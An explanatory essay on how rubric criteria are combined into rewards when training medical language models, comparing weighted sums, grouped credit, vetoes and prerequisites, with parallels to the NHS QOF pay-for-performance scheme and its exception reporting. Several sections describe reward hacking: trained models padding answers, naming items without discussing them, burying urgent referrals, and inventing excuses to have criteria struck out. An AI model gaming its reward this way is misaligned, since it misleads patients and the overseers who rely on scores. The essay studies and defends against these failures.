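The verdict is 1 if the grader finds what the criterion describes and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on the reliability of criteria, includes negative weights in the numerator but not the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

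In this formula, each criterion adds its share of the reward regardless of the others. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011), who compared ways of rating doctors' diabetes care, call a weighted average a compensatory model because good results on some items make up for bad results on others. The QOF is also compensatory, since a practice can replace points it loses on blood pressure with points for vaccination. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, a review of such scores in health care, warns that a summary can obscure serious failings.

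### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a man writes that he has had chest pressure and left arm pain for twenty minutes. An invented rubric for his question has six equally weighted criteria in two groups, and the model being trained has written three answers.

| Criterion | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Group one:* tells him to call an ambulance now | + | | |
| Says that this may be a heart attack | + | + | + |
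| Tells him not to drive himself | + | + | + |
| *Group two:* lists other causes of chest pain | | + | + |
| Describes the tests a hospital may do | | + | + |
| Explains how to lower long-term risk | | | + |
| **Weighted sum** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| **Credit for complete groups only** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

This man needs answer X, but it has the lowest weighted sum. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update would make the model more likely to give answers like Z and less likely to give answers like X.

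In the last row, an answer earns half the reward for each group in which it meets all three criteria. Y earns nothing because it misses at least one criterion in each group. Z ties with X because completing the second group is worth as much as completing the first. With grouping, meeting one criterion can't make up for missing another in the same group, but completing one group can still make up for failing the other.

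A designer could instead give the ambulance criterion more weight. In this rubric, X overtakes Z once that weight passes 3. In a rubric of 30 criteria, the weight would have to exceed 27 for an answer that meets only the first group to overtake one that meets everything except the referral. Real weights cover a much narrower range. Gunjal and colleagues used a model to write their criteria. Their prompt describes an answer that lacks an essential item as invalid, but gives that item a weight of 5, compared with 1 or 2 for an optional item. With the fixed weights they used in training, four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one.

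### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

The September 2026 paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether training exploits this weakness. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public dataset with roughly 30 criteria per question. ByteDance's model Doubao-mini graded the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded coverage and appropriateness afterwards. The team ran each method three times with different random seeds.

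After training on the weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 in the three runs, so the drop was not due to a single bad run. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline happened early in training.

One test conversation consists of the words "My baby has a fever." Physicians had agreed on two criteria for the answer. It should recommend care with suitable urgency, without burying the referral in text, and it should either ask for the missing facts or say what to do in each likely case. The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long and met neither criterion.

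The consensus criteria might penalize answers for being long, so the researchers also had two models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with no tie or inconsistent verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in 94%.

Language models, not clinicians, gave all of these verdicts. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 that physicians reached with one another. Its agreement was weakest on complex responses, at 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians. There is good evidence of a fall, but its exact size is uncertain because it depends on the grader. The fall was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training grader.

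### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers also checked the reward itself for the incentive, without training a model. They applied one kind of edit at a time to the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

They compared the weighted sum with three alternatives. The first keeps the wording of the criteria but sorts them into groups, and a group earns credit only if every criterion in it is met. In the second, a grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score. The third is their own method, ProRubric. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, then rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

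The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One overall mark | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
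| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rewording should not change the score, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, adding a name raised the score by seven points and deleting the most important advice barely lowered it, so an answer that did both would score higher than the original. Adding correct material that nobody asked for raised the score even more, by 22.7 points.

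The alternatives remove most of the gain from naming an item, and two of them penalize the needless test. None heavily penalizes deleting the key advice. For the grouped rewards, a likely reason is that a deletion lowers the reward only if the group was complete beforehand, and the base model's groups often weren't.

The same logic applies to improvements. Suppose training makes a model slightly more likely to meet one criterion. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises by that increase times the criterion's share of the total weight. Under grouping, it rises by

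increase in probability × group's share of the weight × probability that the answer meets all the group's other criteria

if the criteria are independent. In the chest-pain rubric, the weighted sum multiplies any increase by 0.17. Grouping multiplies it by 0.41 if the model meets each of the other two criteria 90% of the time, but by only 0.05 if it meets each 30% of the time. Grouping therefore strongly rewards finishing a nearly complete group and gives little encouragement to start on one that the model does badly.

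Designers can run this test on their own rubric with a grader and a few hundred answers. The test would have revealed the reward for naming things before anyone spent money on training.

### Changing the aggregation and nothing else

The next experiments repeated the smaller model's training with one change at a time. In the table, KL is the penalty for drifting from the base model, and the value after it is the penalty's strength.

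| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
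| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Shortening answers by 42% barely helped, although length had seemed the likely cause. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, and penalized answers for needless tests. The chest-pain example suggests that these changes were too small, because two dozen other criteria can still outweigh a criterion with triple weight.

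When GPT-5.6-luna replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader for evaluation, it ranked eleven of the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This check did not replace the grader that computed the training reward, so it does not rule out a fault in that grader.

A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness, mostly by keeping the model close to its starting point. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric gave a more useful compromise, with an appropriateness score of 48.0 and coverage about four points above the base model's.

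Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is the best evidence that summing the criteria is itself harmful. Giving one overall mark and using ProRubric each recovered slightly more, but the differences among the three methods are small compared with the spread between seeds. All-or-nothing credit within each group does not seem essential, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit reached 36.3. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own.

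All three are still at least 17 points below the base model, so the weighted sum is only part of the problem. Criteria missing from the rubric could explain the rest of the gap. Adding one criterion about staying on the question raised the weighted sum's result to 34.2.

Some of the remainder probably also arises because points in one group can make up for points lost in another. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into emergency recognition (59 points), possible diagnoses (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 75% of the reward. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's original weights, so a topic counts for more when the rubric's author writes more criteria about it, whether or not it matters more to the patient.

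The best appropriateness score, 66.3, was well above the base model's and came from a method with no rubric reward. The researchers fine-tuned the base model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, which its creators had chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model also matched ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). The comparison is inexact because the imitation set mixed medical questions with science, writing and dialogue. Imitation also lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 59.5. Still, these results suggest that using a rubric to pick the best of six answers did far less damage than hundreds of updates against the same kind of rubric. That is a reason for developers to try imitation first and use a rubric reward only if it does better.

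With the weighted sum, appropriateness on a separate set of general criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and professional writing. The researchers could not explain the rise.

### All-or-none measurement in health care

Health researchers had already tried all-or-none measurement, the opposite of a compensatory score. A patient counts as well treated only after receiving every item of care that applies. Nolan and Berwick (2006) argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that this sets a higher standard for performance. A patient with diabetes needs both the eye check and the blood pressure control, and neither replaces the other.

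de Wet, McKay and Bowie (2012), in *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach*, applied the idea to nine Scottish practices. Among 2,398 patients with diabetes, the share who met each single indicator ranged from 83% to 98.5%, but only 58.4% met them all. The practices reached most of the upper payment thresholds, so the QOF gave them little reason to look for the other 41.6%.

If missed indicators had been spread randomly across patients, fewer than half of the patients would have met every indicator. The actual share was higher because some patients missed several, which an average over indicators does not show. The study was small, and the researchers did not know whether using such scores for payment or management would improve patients' health.

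In the same data, a single item largely determined one practice's all-or-none score. Among its patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 96% had a yearly review and 94% had a flu vaccination, but only 52% had a recorded lung-function test, so the practice scored 48%. Another practice could get the same score by omitting care that is much more dangerous to miss.

Vogeli, Kang and Landrum (2009) studied the records of 2.3 million patients in American hospitals. The share who received all applicable care was 82.8% for heart attacks, 57.3% for heart failure and 41.7% for pneumonia. Patients eligible for more items were less likely to receive all of them, and certain items had a large effect on the result. A hospital that delivers each item 95% of the time, independently, would score 86% on a list of three items and 66% on a list of eight. Scores for lists of different lengths are therefore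 not comparable.

Patients with complicated illnesses can also make a hospital look worse. American hospitals must report whether they complete the steps for treating sepsis in a measure called SEP-1, and Medicare is moving from paying hospitals for reporting to paying them according to what they report. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* followed 590 patients. Care more often failed to comply with SEP-1 when patients were confused, had no fever or had several other diseases. Patients whose care complied seemed more likely to survive, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for such differences.

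Only some of these drawbacks carry over to model training. GRPO compares answers to the same question, which share a rubric, so it doesn't matter that long rubrics are harder to complete than short ones. A bigger problem is that a group may contain no complete answer, in which case the model will learn nothing from that question. If a model meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently, only about 4% of its answers will meet them all, and a group of eight answers will contain no complete one about 70% of the time.

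*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came close to this situation when it merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail description. Nearly two thirds of the groups earned identical rewards. Appropriateness still reached 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the version with several groups.

### Vetoes and prerequisites

A veto applies the all-or-none rule only to the few items that can make an answer unsafe. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses criteria for medical correctness as what it calls a circuit breaker on its other scores. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately when evaluating answers, so that a high average can't hide them. Its safety score covers harmful statements but not omissions, so it would not catch a missing emergency referral.

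If the ambulance criterion were a veto in the chest-pain example, Y and Z would earn nothing and X would keep its 0.50. The weakness of a veto is that the whole reward depends on one verdict. If the grader overlooks the referral in one good answer out of ten, that answer earns nothing.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule called GEAR. A language model first draws a graph of each rubric, showing which criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for citing evidence, for instance, should shrink if the facts are wrong. Each criterion then earns

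adjusted credit = grader's score × [q + (1 − q) × r]

where q is the adjusted credit of its prerequisite and r is the fraction it keeps if the prerequisite fails. The fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the prerequisite decides whether the criterion applies at all. A criterion with several prerequisites is multiplied by one bracket for each.

If the ambulance criterion is a strong prerequisite for the other five, Z keeps a fifth of its five credits and scores 0.17, and Y scores 0.13. X still scores 0.50, so it now leads clearly.

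Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations when trained with GEAR, compared with 56.7 with the weighted sum and 54.6 with a strict version that cancelled all dependent credit. The order was the same for a second model. A graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, so the gain depends on having sensible links. Two annotators checked 180 links and judged 92% valid, but they did not look for missing ones.

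Lv and colleagues suggest that the strict rule did worse because it removes deserved credit whenever the grader makes a mistake. That is a reason to be careful with vetoes, although a graph with about eleven links per rubric contains far more vetoes than a designer would choose by hand. Blinded raters preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medicine was right. The experiment therefore does not show whether GEAR would prevent the fall in appropriateness. GEAR also cannot represent alternatives, such as two treatments when the patient needs only one.

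### Bonuses, thresholds and random omission

Some rules still add up the criteria but change how the total determines the reward. Zheng and colleagues use a threshold to evaluate models on their Chinese test, because an average rewards scattered correct points in answers that omit safety checks. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria earns nothing, and credit then rises with each further criterion. But the score still depends on how many criteria an answer meets, not which ones. With a threshold of three, the chest-pain answers would score 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and Z would still rank first.

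Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues added a bonus for completeness in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). Their hybrid reward gives up to 15 points for the weighted share of criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for faults, and adds 5 if the answer has every merit and no faults. Another version raises the score to the power 1.2 and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the number of criteria.

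A 14-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.362 on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions before training. After training, its accuracy was 0.396 with a weighted sum that used fixed category weights, 0.412 with one overall mark, 0.498 with the hybrid reward and 0.502 with the version that adjusts for rubric size. Only automated graders checked the answers.

The researchers attribute much of the gain to stronger learning from long rubrics, but their formulas make this doubtful. The factor for rubric size is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for those answers. The gain must come from another difference, perhaps in how faults are handled or in using individual weights instead of four fixed categories. Neither version would rank X above Z.

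*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion works only some of the time. All answers to a question are graded on the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. Leaving out half the criteria raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 28.2 to 30.1, and a four-billion-parameter model's from 23.2 to 26.2. These scores were given by a stronger grader and averaged over the last third of training. For the smallest model, leaving out half the criteria made no difference, but leaving out 30% added 1.7 points.

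The best scores during training were almost the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly slows later decline. It doesn't eliminate compensation, because Z still scores 0.83 and X 0.50 when averaged over many random selections.

Dropout works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results at every model size. In the same medical experiment, a method that gave more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed did worse than the plain sum (27.0 against 28.2). Such criteria offer the most to learn from, but the model may also be learning to exploit them.

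A single total can also hide differences between answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that the weighted average varied less between answers to the same question than any of the separate scores for accuracy, completeness, communication and two other classes of criteria. If one answer is accurate but confusing and another is clear but wrong, they may get the same total, and GRPO then treats them as equally good.

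### Choosing a rule

The table scores the chest-pain answers under each rule that gives them a fixed result.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Every improvement counts, and anyone can trace the score | Easy items replace critical ones |
| Threshold of three criteria | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No credit for a few scattered points | Any three criteria will do |
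| Hybrid bonus, rescaled to 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Extra reason to finish the list | Long rubrics rarely trigger the bonus |
| Complete groups | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Raised appropriateness with the criteria unchanged | One group can replace another |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.17 | Tolerates some grading errors | Needs a correct graph |
| Veto | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Nothing can replace the referral | One wrong verdict cancels the reward |
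| All-or-none | 0 | 0 | 0 | Matches what a patient needs | Often gives no signal to learn from |

The table has no row for a single overall mark because its result depends on the grader's judgement. This is the simplest replacement for a weighted sum, since it needs no groups or graph, and it did as well as ProRubric on appropriateness. However, developers can no longer see which criterion led to the reward, so errors are harder to find.

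A short rubric with independent criteria can keep the weighted sum. For a long medical rubric, the evidence favours scoring by complete groups or giving one overall mark, with a modest KL penalty. If one group contains the urgent decision, a designer can also make it a strong prerequisite for the rest. In the chest-pain example, X would keep 0.50, Y would score 0 and Z would drop to 0.10. None of the experiments above tested that combination, so it would need the edit test, then a trial run scored on criteria kept out of training.

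## Allowing exceptions for patients the criteria do not fit

A criterion can be based on excellent trials and still be wrong for some patients. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting, prevent strokes in many people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but they are dangerous for someone who also has a bleeding stomach ulcer. Without exceptions, a payment scheme or a rubric rewards recommending the drug even to the patient with the ulcer.

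NHS England's *2019/20 General Medical Services (GMS) contract Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (2019) offered practices up to 12 points for giving anticoagulants to patients with atrial fibrillation and a raised risk of stroke, with thresholds of 40% and 70% of patients treated. A point was worth £187.74, so each extra percentage point between those thresholds earned about £75 before adjustments. In that range, a practice with 100 such patients would gain about £75 for each additional patient it treated, including any whom the drug might harm.

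The QOF's designers foresaw this danger, and *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) describes two protections. Upper thresholds below 100% let a practice earn the full amount while leaving some patients untreated, and exception reporting lets a doctor remove a particular patient from an indicator's count. The upper threshold alone doesn't help a practice below it, because every untreated patient lowers the practice's income, whatever the reason.

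### The permitted reasons

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes*, sort the original reasons into three groups.

| Group | Reasons |
| --- | --- |
| Logistical | The patient joined the practice or received the diagnosis only recently, or the necessary service is not available |
| Contraindication or unsuitability | The patient has an allergy to the drug, cannot tolerate it, already takes the highest tolerable dose, has another illness that makes treatment inappropriate, or is terminally ill or extremely frail |
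| Informed dissent | The patient refuses to attend, or does not agree to a test or treatment |

Some exceptions applied to more than one indicator. A doctor could remove a terminally ill patient with diabetes from all the diabetes indicators, and could remove a patient who refused blood pressure checks from the blood pressure indicators for every disease.

In April 2019 NHS England replaced exception reporting with "personalised care adjustments". These still remove a patient from the count, but the record-keeping rules are tighter. Before a practice can claim that a patient did not respond, it must send at least two invitations, a week or more apart, and code each one when it goes out. The invitations must be personal, so a notice in the waiting room does not qualify. If several reasons apply, the software uses the first on a fixed list, which places unsuitability and refusal before failure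 to respond.

NHS England's current rules forbid blanket adjustments. A clinician has to consider each patient individually, record a reason an auditor can check, and normally discuss a refusal again every year. The patient stays on the disease register, and the practice is still responsible for their care.

NHS England distinguishes these adjustments from exclusions, which are part of an indicator's definition and need no decision by a doctor. In April 2026 it excluded patients with moderate or severe frailty from the blood pressure indicators for hypertension, a decision doctors previously had to make patient by patient.

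### How exclusions raise a score

With exceptions, achievement is

patients who meet the target ÷ (eligible patients − excepted patients)

Suppose 60 of a practice's 100 patients with atrial fibrillation take an anticoagulant. The practice is two thirds of the way from the 40% threshold to the 70% one, so it earns 8 of the 12 points, or £1,502. If it excepts 15 of the untreated patients without changing anyone's care, its achievement rises to 60 out of 85, or 70.6%, and it earns all 12 points, or £2,253.

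If all 15 had bleeding ulcers, the higher payment is fair, because the practice treated 60 of the 85 people who could safely take the drug. If the practice just never got round to treating them, it has collected £751 it did not earn. The percentage is the same in both cases, so an auditor can only find out which happened by reading the patients' notes.

Practices don't have to give a reason for leaving the other 25 patients untreated, because the upper threshold already allows for them. *Mind the gap*, an analysis of 8,407 English practices in 2005–06, argues that the upper threshold should be 100% once practices can exempt unsuitable patients.

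An exception code can raise a practice's score but never lower it, because a patient with the code counts as a success if they meet the target and is left out of the count if they don't. If 60 of a practice's 100 patients met the target, coding all 100 in advance would change its score from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 60, which is why the ban on blanket adjustments matters.

### How often doctors use exceptions

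In *Pay-for-performance programs in family practices in the United Kingdom* (2006), Doran and colleagues found that a practice's exception rate was the strongest predictor of its reported achievement. Removing patients who missed a target from the calculation raises the percentage who met it, which would explain some of this association.

Their next study was more reassuring. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), the study covered 65 clinical activities in 8,105 English practices in 2005–06. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. The researchers concluded that fears of widespread abuse appeared unfounded.

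Doran and colleagues (2012) reported a median exception rate of 2.7% for 8,229 practices in 2008–09, with informed dissent at 0.44%. The 2.7% covers only 37 of the 62 clinical indicators, so it does not show that the rate had halved in three years. The researchers left out the other 25 because the national data for them did not separate refusals from contraindications. These 25 included all the treatment indicators, where exceptions are most common, with a median of 10.0%. Across all 62 indicators, the median was 4.5%, and informed dissent was between 0.53% and 1.7%.

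Exception rates also depend on where and how exceptions are counted. In *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, Lowrie, McConnachie and colleagues (2017) found a median rate of 7.0% for 29 indicators in Scotland between 2010 and 2013. Patients who ignored three invitations were recorded as dissenting in Scotland but as unsuitable in England. England's national rate was 8.2% in 2023/24, according to a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Merron 2025, *General Practitioners*). NHS Digital (2026) gives rates from 1.8% for smoking to 28.5% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

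All these rates measure exceptions as a share of opportunities to deliver care, so a patient who qualifies for ten indicators is counted ten times. Kontopantelis and colleagues counted patients instead. In 2011–12, 19.8% of patients with at least one of the conditions studied had an exception code, excluding logistical codes. This figure includes patients who later met the target.

There are some signs of gaming. Practices that had missed the full payment for an indicator had exception rates 2.3% higher the following year, on average, than practices that had earned it. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma) also concludes that differences in exception rates between and within practices suggest gaming. But the higher rates after a missed payment could also come from practices documenting genuine exceptions more carefully. High achievement doesn't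 require many exceptions. Of the 1,253 practices in the top fifth for achievement in 2023/24, about two thirds had adjustment rates at or below the national rate.

A high exception rate may also mean that the indicator is faulty. In 2008–09, exceptions added £30.8 million to the cost of the scheme, and two indicators accounted for more than a quarter of that. One of them paid doctors to assess the severity of depression. Many doctors found it unworkable, and in 2011 an advisory committee recommended removing it.

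### Who the excepted patients were

The fullest evidence on individual patients comes from Kontopantelis and colleagues, who studied the records of 2.46 million people with at least one of 16 QOF conditions at 644 practices between 2006 and 2012. The table shows the odds of having an exception code relative to those of a patient with only one condition.

| Number of conditions | Odds ratio, contraindication | Odds ratio, informed dissent |
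| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 4.28 | 2.68 |
| Three | 16.32 | 4.02 |
| Four or more | 68.69 | 5.17 |

Odds ratios this large can overstate the difference between groups if they are read as ratios of probabilities. If 5% of patients with one condition had a contraindication code, a ratio of 68.69 would mean that about 78% of comparable patients with four or more conditions had one, which is about 16 times the proportion. Some of the increase also arises because a patient with four conditions qualifies for many more indicators, and one code on any of them is enough to count. Still, single-disease indicators evidently fit people with several diseases badly.

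The researchers then used each year's exception codes to predict deaths in the following year, in 357 practices with linked national death records. They adjusted for age, sex, smoking, deprivation and all 16 conditions. Patients with a contraindication code had a 37% higher death rate than those without one (hazard ratio 1.37, 99% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.40). For patients with an informed dissent code, the death rate was 20% higher (1.20, 1.17 to 1.24).

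This does not show that exemption harmed anyone. Doctors may except patients for terminal illness or extreme frailty, so many of these patients were already close to death when they were excepted. The analysis adjusts for which of the 16 conditions a patient had, but not for how severe they were or for illnesses outside the QOF. Unmeasured differences in illness probably explain less of the result for informed dissent, because the number of conditions predicts refusal less strongly than it predicts a contraindication. But people who refuse a QOF check may also ignore other medical advice or take more risks with their health. It would be surprising if missing the checks raised deaths by a fifth within a year, when payment for the same indicators had no clear effect on mortality.

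For diabetes, the researchers also checked how many excepted patients met the standard anyway. On average 48% did, ranging from 8% for treating early signs of kidney damage to 80% for measuring blood pressure. Practices gained nothing by excepting these patients, because a patient who met the standard counted as a success even with an exception recorded. One likely explanation is that some patients refused a review and then had their blood pressure measured at another visit. Doctors may also have used the exception codes too readily. Any dishonest exceptions that raised a practice's pay must be among the other 52%, and finding them would require checking whether the recorded reasons were true.

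Kontopantelis and colleagues conclude that doctors generally used exceptions properly, but they worry about inequality. In Scotland, the odds of an informed dissent code were about twice as high in practices serving the most deprived communities as in those serving the least deprived. The difference in England was tiny (medians of 0.45% and 0.42%), perhaps because the English figure leaves out people who never replied. In a review of earlier reviews, *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues (2025) found that older, poorer and sicker patients were slightly more likely to be excepted.

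There is still a strong case for allowing exceptions. Under a Californian scheme, some practices forced patients who did not follow medical advice off their lists. British practices could respect a patient's refusal without losing money, so they had no financial reason to do this. More than 100,000 patients with asthma actively declined a review in 2008–09. All exceptions together cost £0.58 per patient that year, a small amount to spend on removing a motive for doctors to pressure patients or treat them unsafely.

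### When a rubric criterion does not fit

Rubric writers usually write a training rubric for one question, so they can leave out criteria that do not suit the user. Mismatches still arise when a checklist serves many questions, when a criterion comes from a guideline for the typical patient, or when the writer misses a detail, such as the drug that caused leg swelling in the 87-year-old woman with heart failure.

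Suppose a man with atrial fibrillation asks how to avoid a stroke and mentions that he has a bleeding stomach ulcer. Suppose also that answers are scored on an atrial fibrillation checklist with ten equally weighted criteria, including one for recommending an anticoagulant and one for explaining how to take it. Answers P and Q each meet six of the other eight. P warns him not to start an anticoagulant while he is bleeding, and Q recommends one and explains how to take it.

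| Treatment of the two anticoagulant criteria | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep them | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Strike them out only if the answer misses them | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Strike them out for every answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Replace them with one: warns against an anticoagulant while he is bleeding | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Without an exception, training favours the dangerous answer. The second row follows the QOF's rule that meeting an item earns credit even when an exception applies. P's score rises from six out of ten to six out of eight, but Q keeps its credit for the drug and still ranks first. That rule does little harm when the item is a blood pressure reading, but a rubric should not copy it for treatments.

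Striking out both criteria for every answer removes the reward for dangerous advice, but only the replacement criterion rewards the model for choosing P. Under the QOF, doctors still owe care to a patient they have excepted, and a replacement criterion applies the same principle to the reward.

### Three ways to write an exception

The simplest way to allow an exception is to write it into the rubric, as the QOF now does for frailty. A rubric author who has read the man's message includes a criterion for the warning and leaves out the one for the recommendation. HealthBench similarly attaches its consensus criteria to only some of its conversations. This adds no work at grading time, but it depends on the author noticing the ulcer.

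Conditional criteria suit a checklist that is used for many questions, but they need to cover patients who don't meet the condition. "Recommends an anticoagulant if the patient is not bleeding" doesn't make clear whether a grader should choose "met" or "not met" when the patient is bleeding. The grader may credit one answer because it didn't break the rule and refuse another because it didn't recommend an anticoagulant. A better version is "recommends an anticoagulant if the patient is not bleeding, and otherwise advises against starting one and says who should review the decision". This is longer and harder to grade, so an author who already knows whether the patient is bleeding should include only the part that applies.

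GEAR's strictest links, described in the previous section, look similar, but their prerequisites are other criteria, so the result depends on what the answer contains. The man's ulcer is a fact about the patient, so it should count regardless of the answer.

The third way is to let the grader mark a criterion "not applicable", which removes it from both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted-sum formula. If no criterion applies, the reward is undefined and the question should be dropped from the training set.

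In GRPO, how the program scores an exception matters less than whether it does so consistently. If it treats a criterion the same way for every answer to a question, the advantages are the same whether it removes the criterion, credits every answer or credits none, because each choice only shifts or rescales the whole group's rewards. The choice does change P's reported score, which would be 0.75 with the criterion removed, 0.80 with it credited and 0.60 with it not credited.

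This no longer holds if the program gives credit only for complete groups of criteria. If no answer can earn credit for an unsuitable criterion, no answer can complete its group, and the other criteria in that group stop influencing training. A designer who uses grouping therefore has to remove the unsuitable criterion and score the group on the rest.

### Who should declare the exception

In the QOF, the practice that receives the money also declares most of the exceptions. Professional duty and the chance of an inspection discourage it from declaring them improperly. A model in training has no such restraint, so it would be a mistake to let its answers decide which criteria apply.

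The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a rubric has *n* equally weighted criteria and an answer meets *m* of them. Meeting one more raises the reward by 1/*n*. Having a missed criterion struck out raises it by *m*/(*n* − 1) − *m*/*n*. Dividing the second by the first gives

value of an excuse ÷ value of meeting the criterion = *m* ÷ (*n* − 1)

When an answer meets six of ten criteria, excusing one of the unmet criteria raises its score two thirds as much as meeting it would. When an answer meets nine, excusing the last one raises the score as much as meeting it. A sentence such as "this treatment is not suitable for you" is much easier to produce than a correct treatment plan, so training would probably make such sentences more common whether or not they were true.

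A grader that decides on exceptions while reading an answer has a similar weakness, because the answer can influence its decision. Suppose all ten criteria apply to a question. An answer that meets seven scores 0.70. Another that meets only six, but includes plausible excuses for missing two of the others, scores 0.75 if the grader accepts the excuses and drops those two criteria.

A grader can decide which criteria apply before any answers exist, so that nothing the trained model writes can affect the decision. The grader reads only the conversation and the rubric, marks each criterion as applicable or not, and quotes the user's words that justify each exception. The program then applies those verdicts to all 8 or 16 answers. This takes one extra grader call per question. A clinician can review the exceptions that concern urgent care or dangerous drugs.

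The model should still be able to tell a user that a standard treatment is unsuitable. It should earn credit for this through a criterion that requires an explanation, as P did in the last row of the table.

### Testing difficult cases

A designer can check whether exceptions work by writing pairs of questions that are identical except for one fact that should change the advice. The table gives an example for each of the QOF's groups.

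| Group | Fact added to the question | Criterion to strike out | Criterion to put in its place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistical | The local clinic cannot do the scan | Recommends a scan there | Suggests a test or referral within reach |
| Contraindication | The user has a penicillin allergy | Recommends amoxicillin | Says to avoid penicillins and ask for an alternative |
| Informed dissent | The user understands the risks and has decided against insulin | Recommends starting insulin | Respects the decision, discusses other options and offers to return to it |

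For each pair, the grader should mark the original criterion as applicable in only one version, and the model's advice should change between the two. To test the grader further, evaluators can leave the question unchanged and add a false excuse to the answer, such as an allergy the user never mentioned. The grader's verdicts on exceptions should stay the same.

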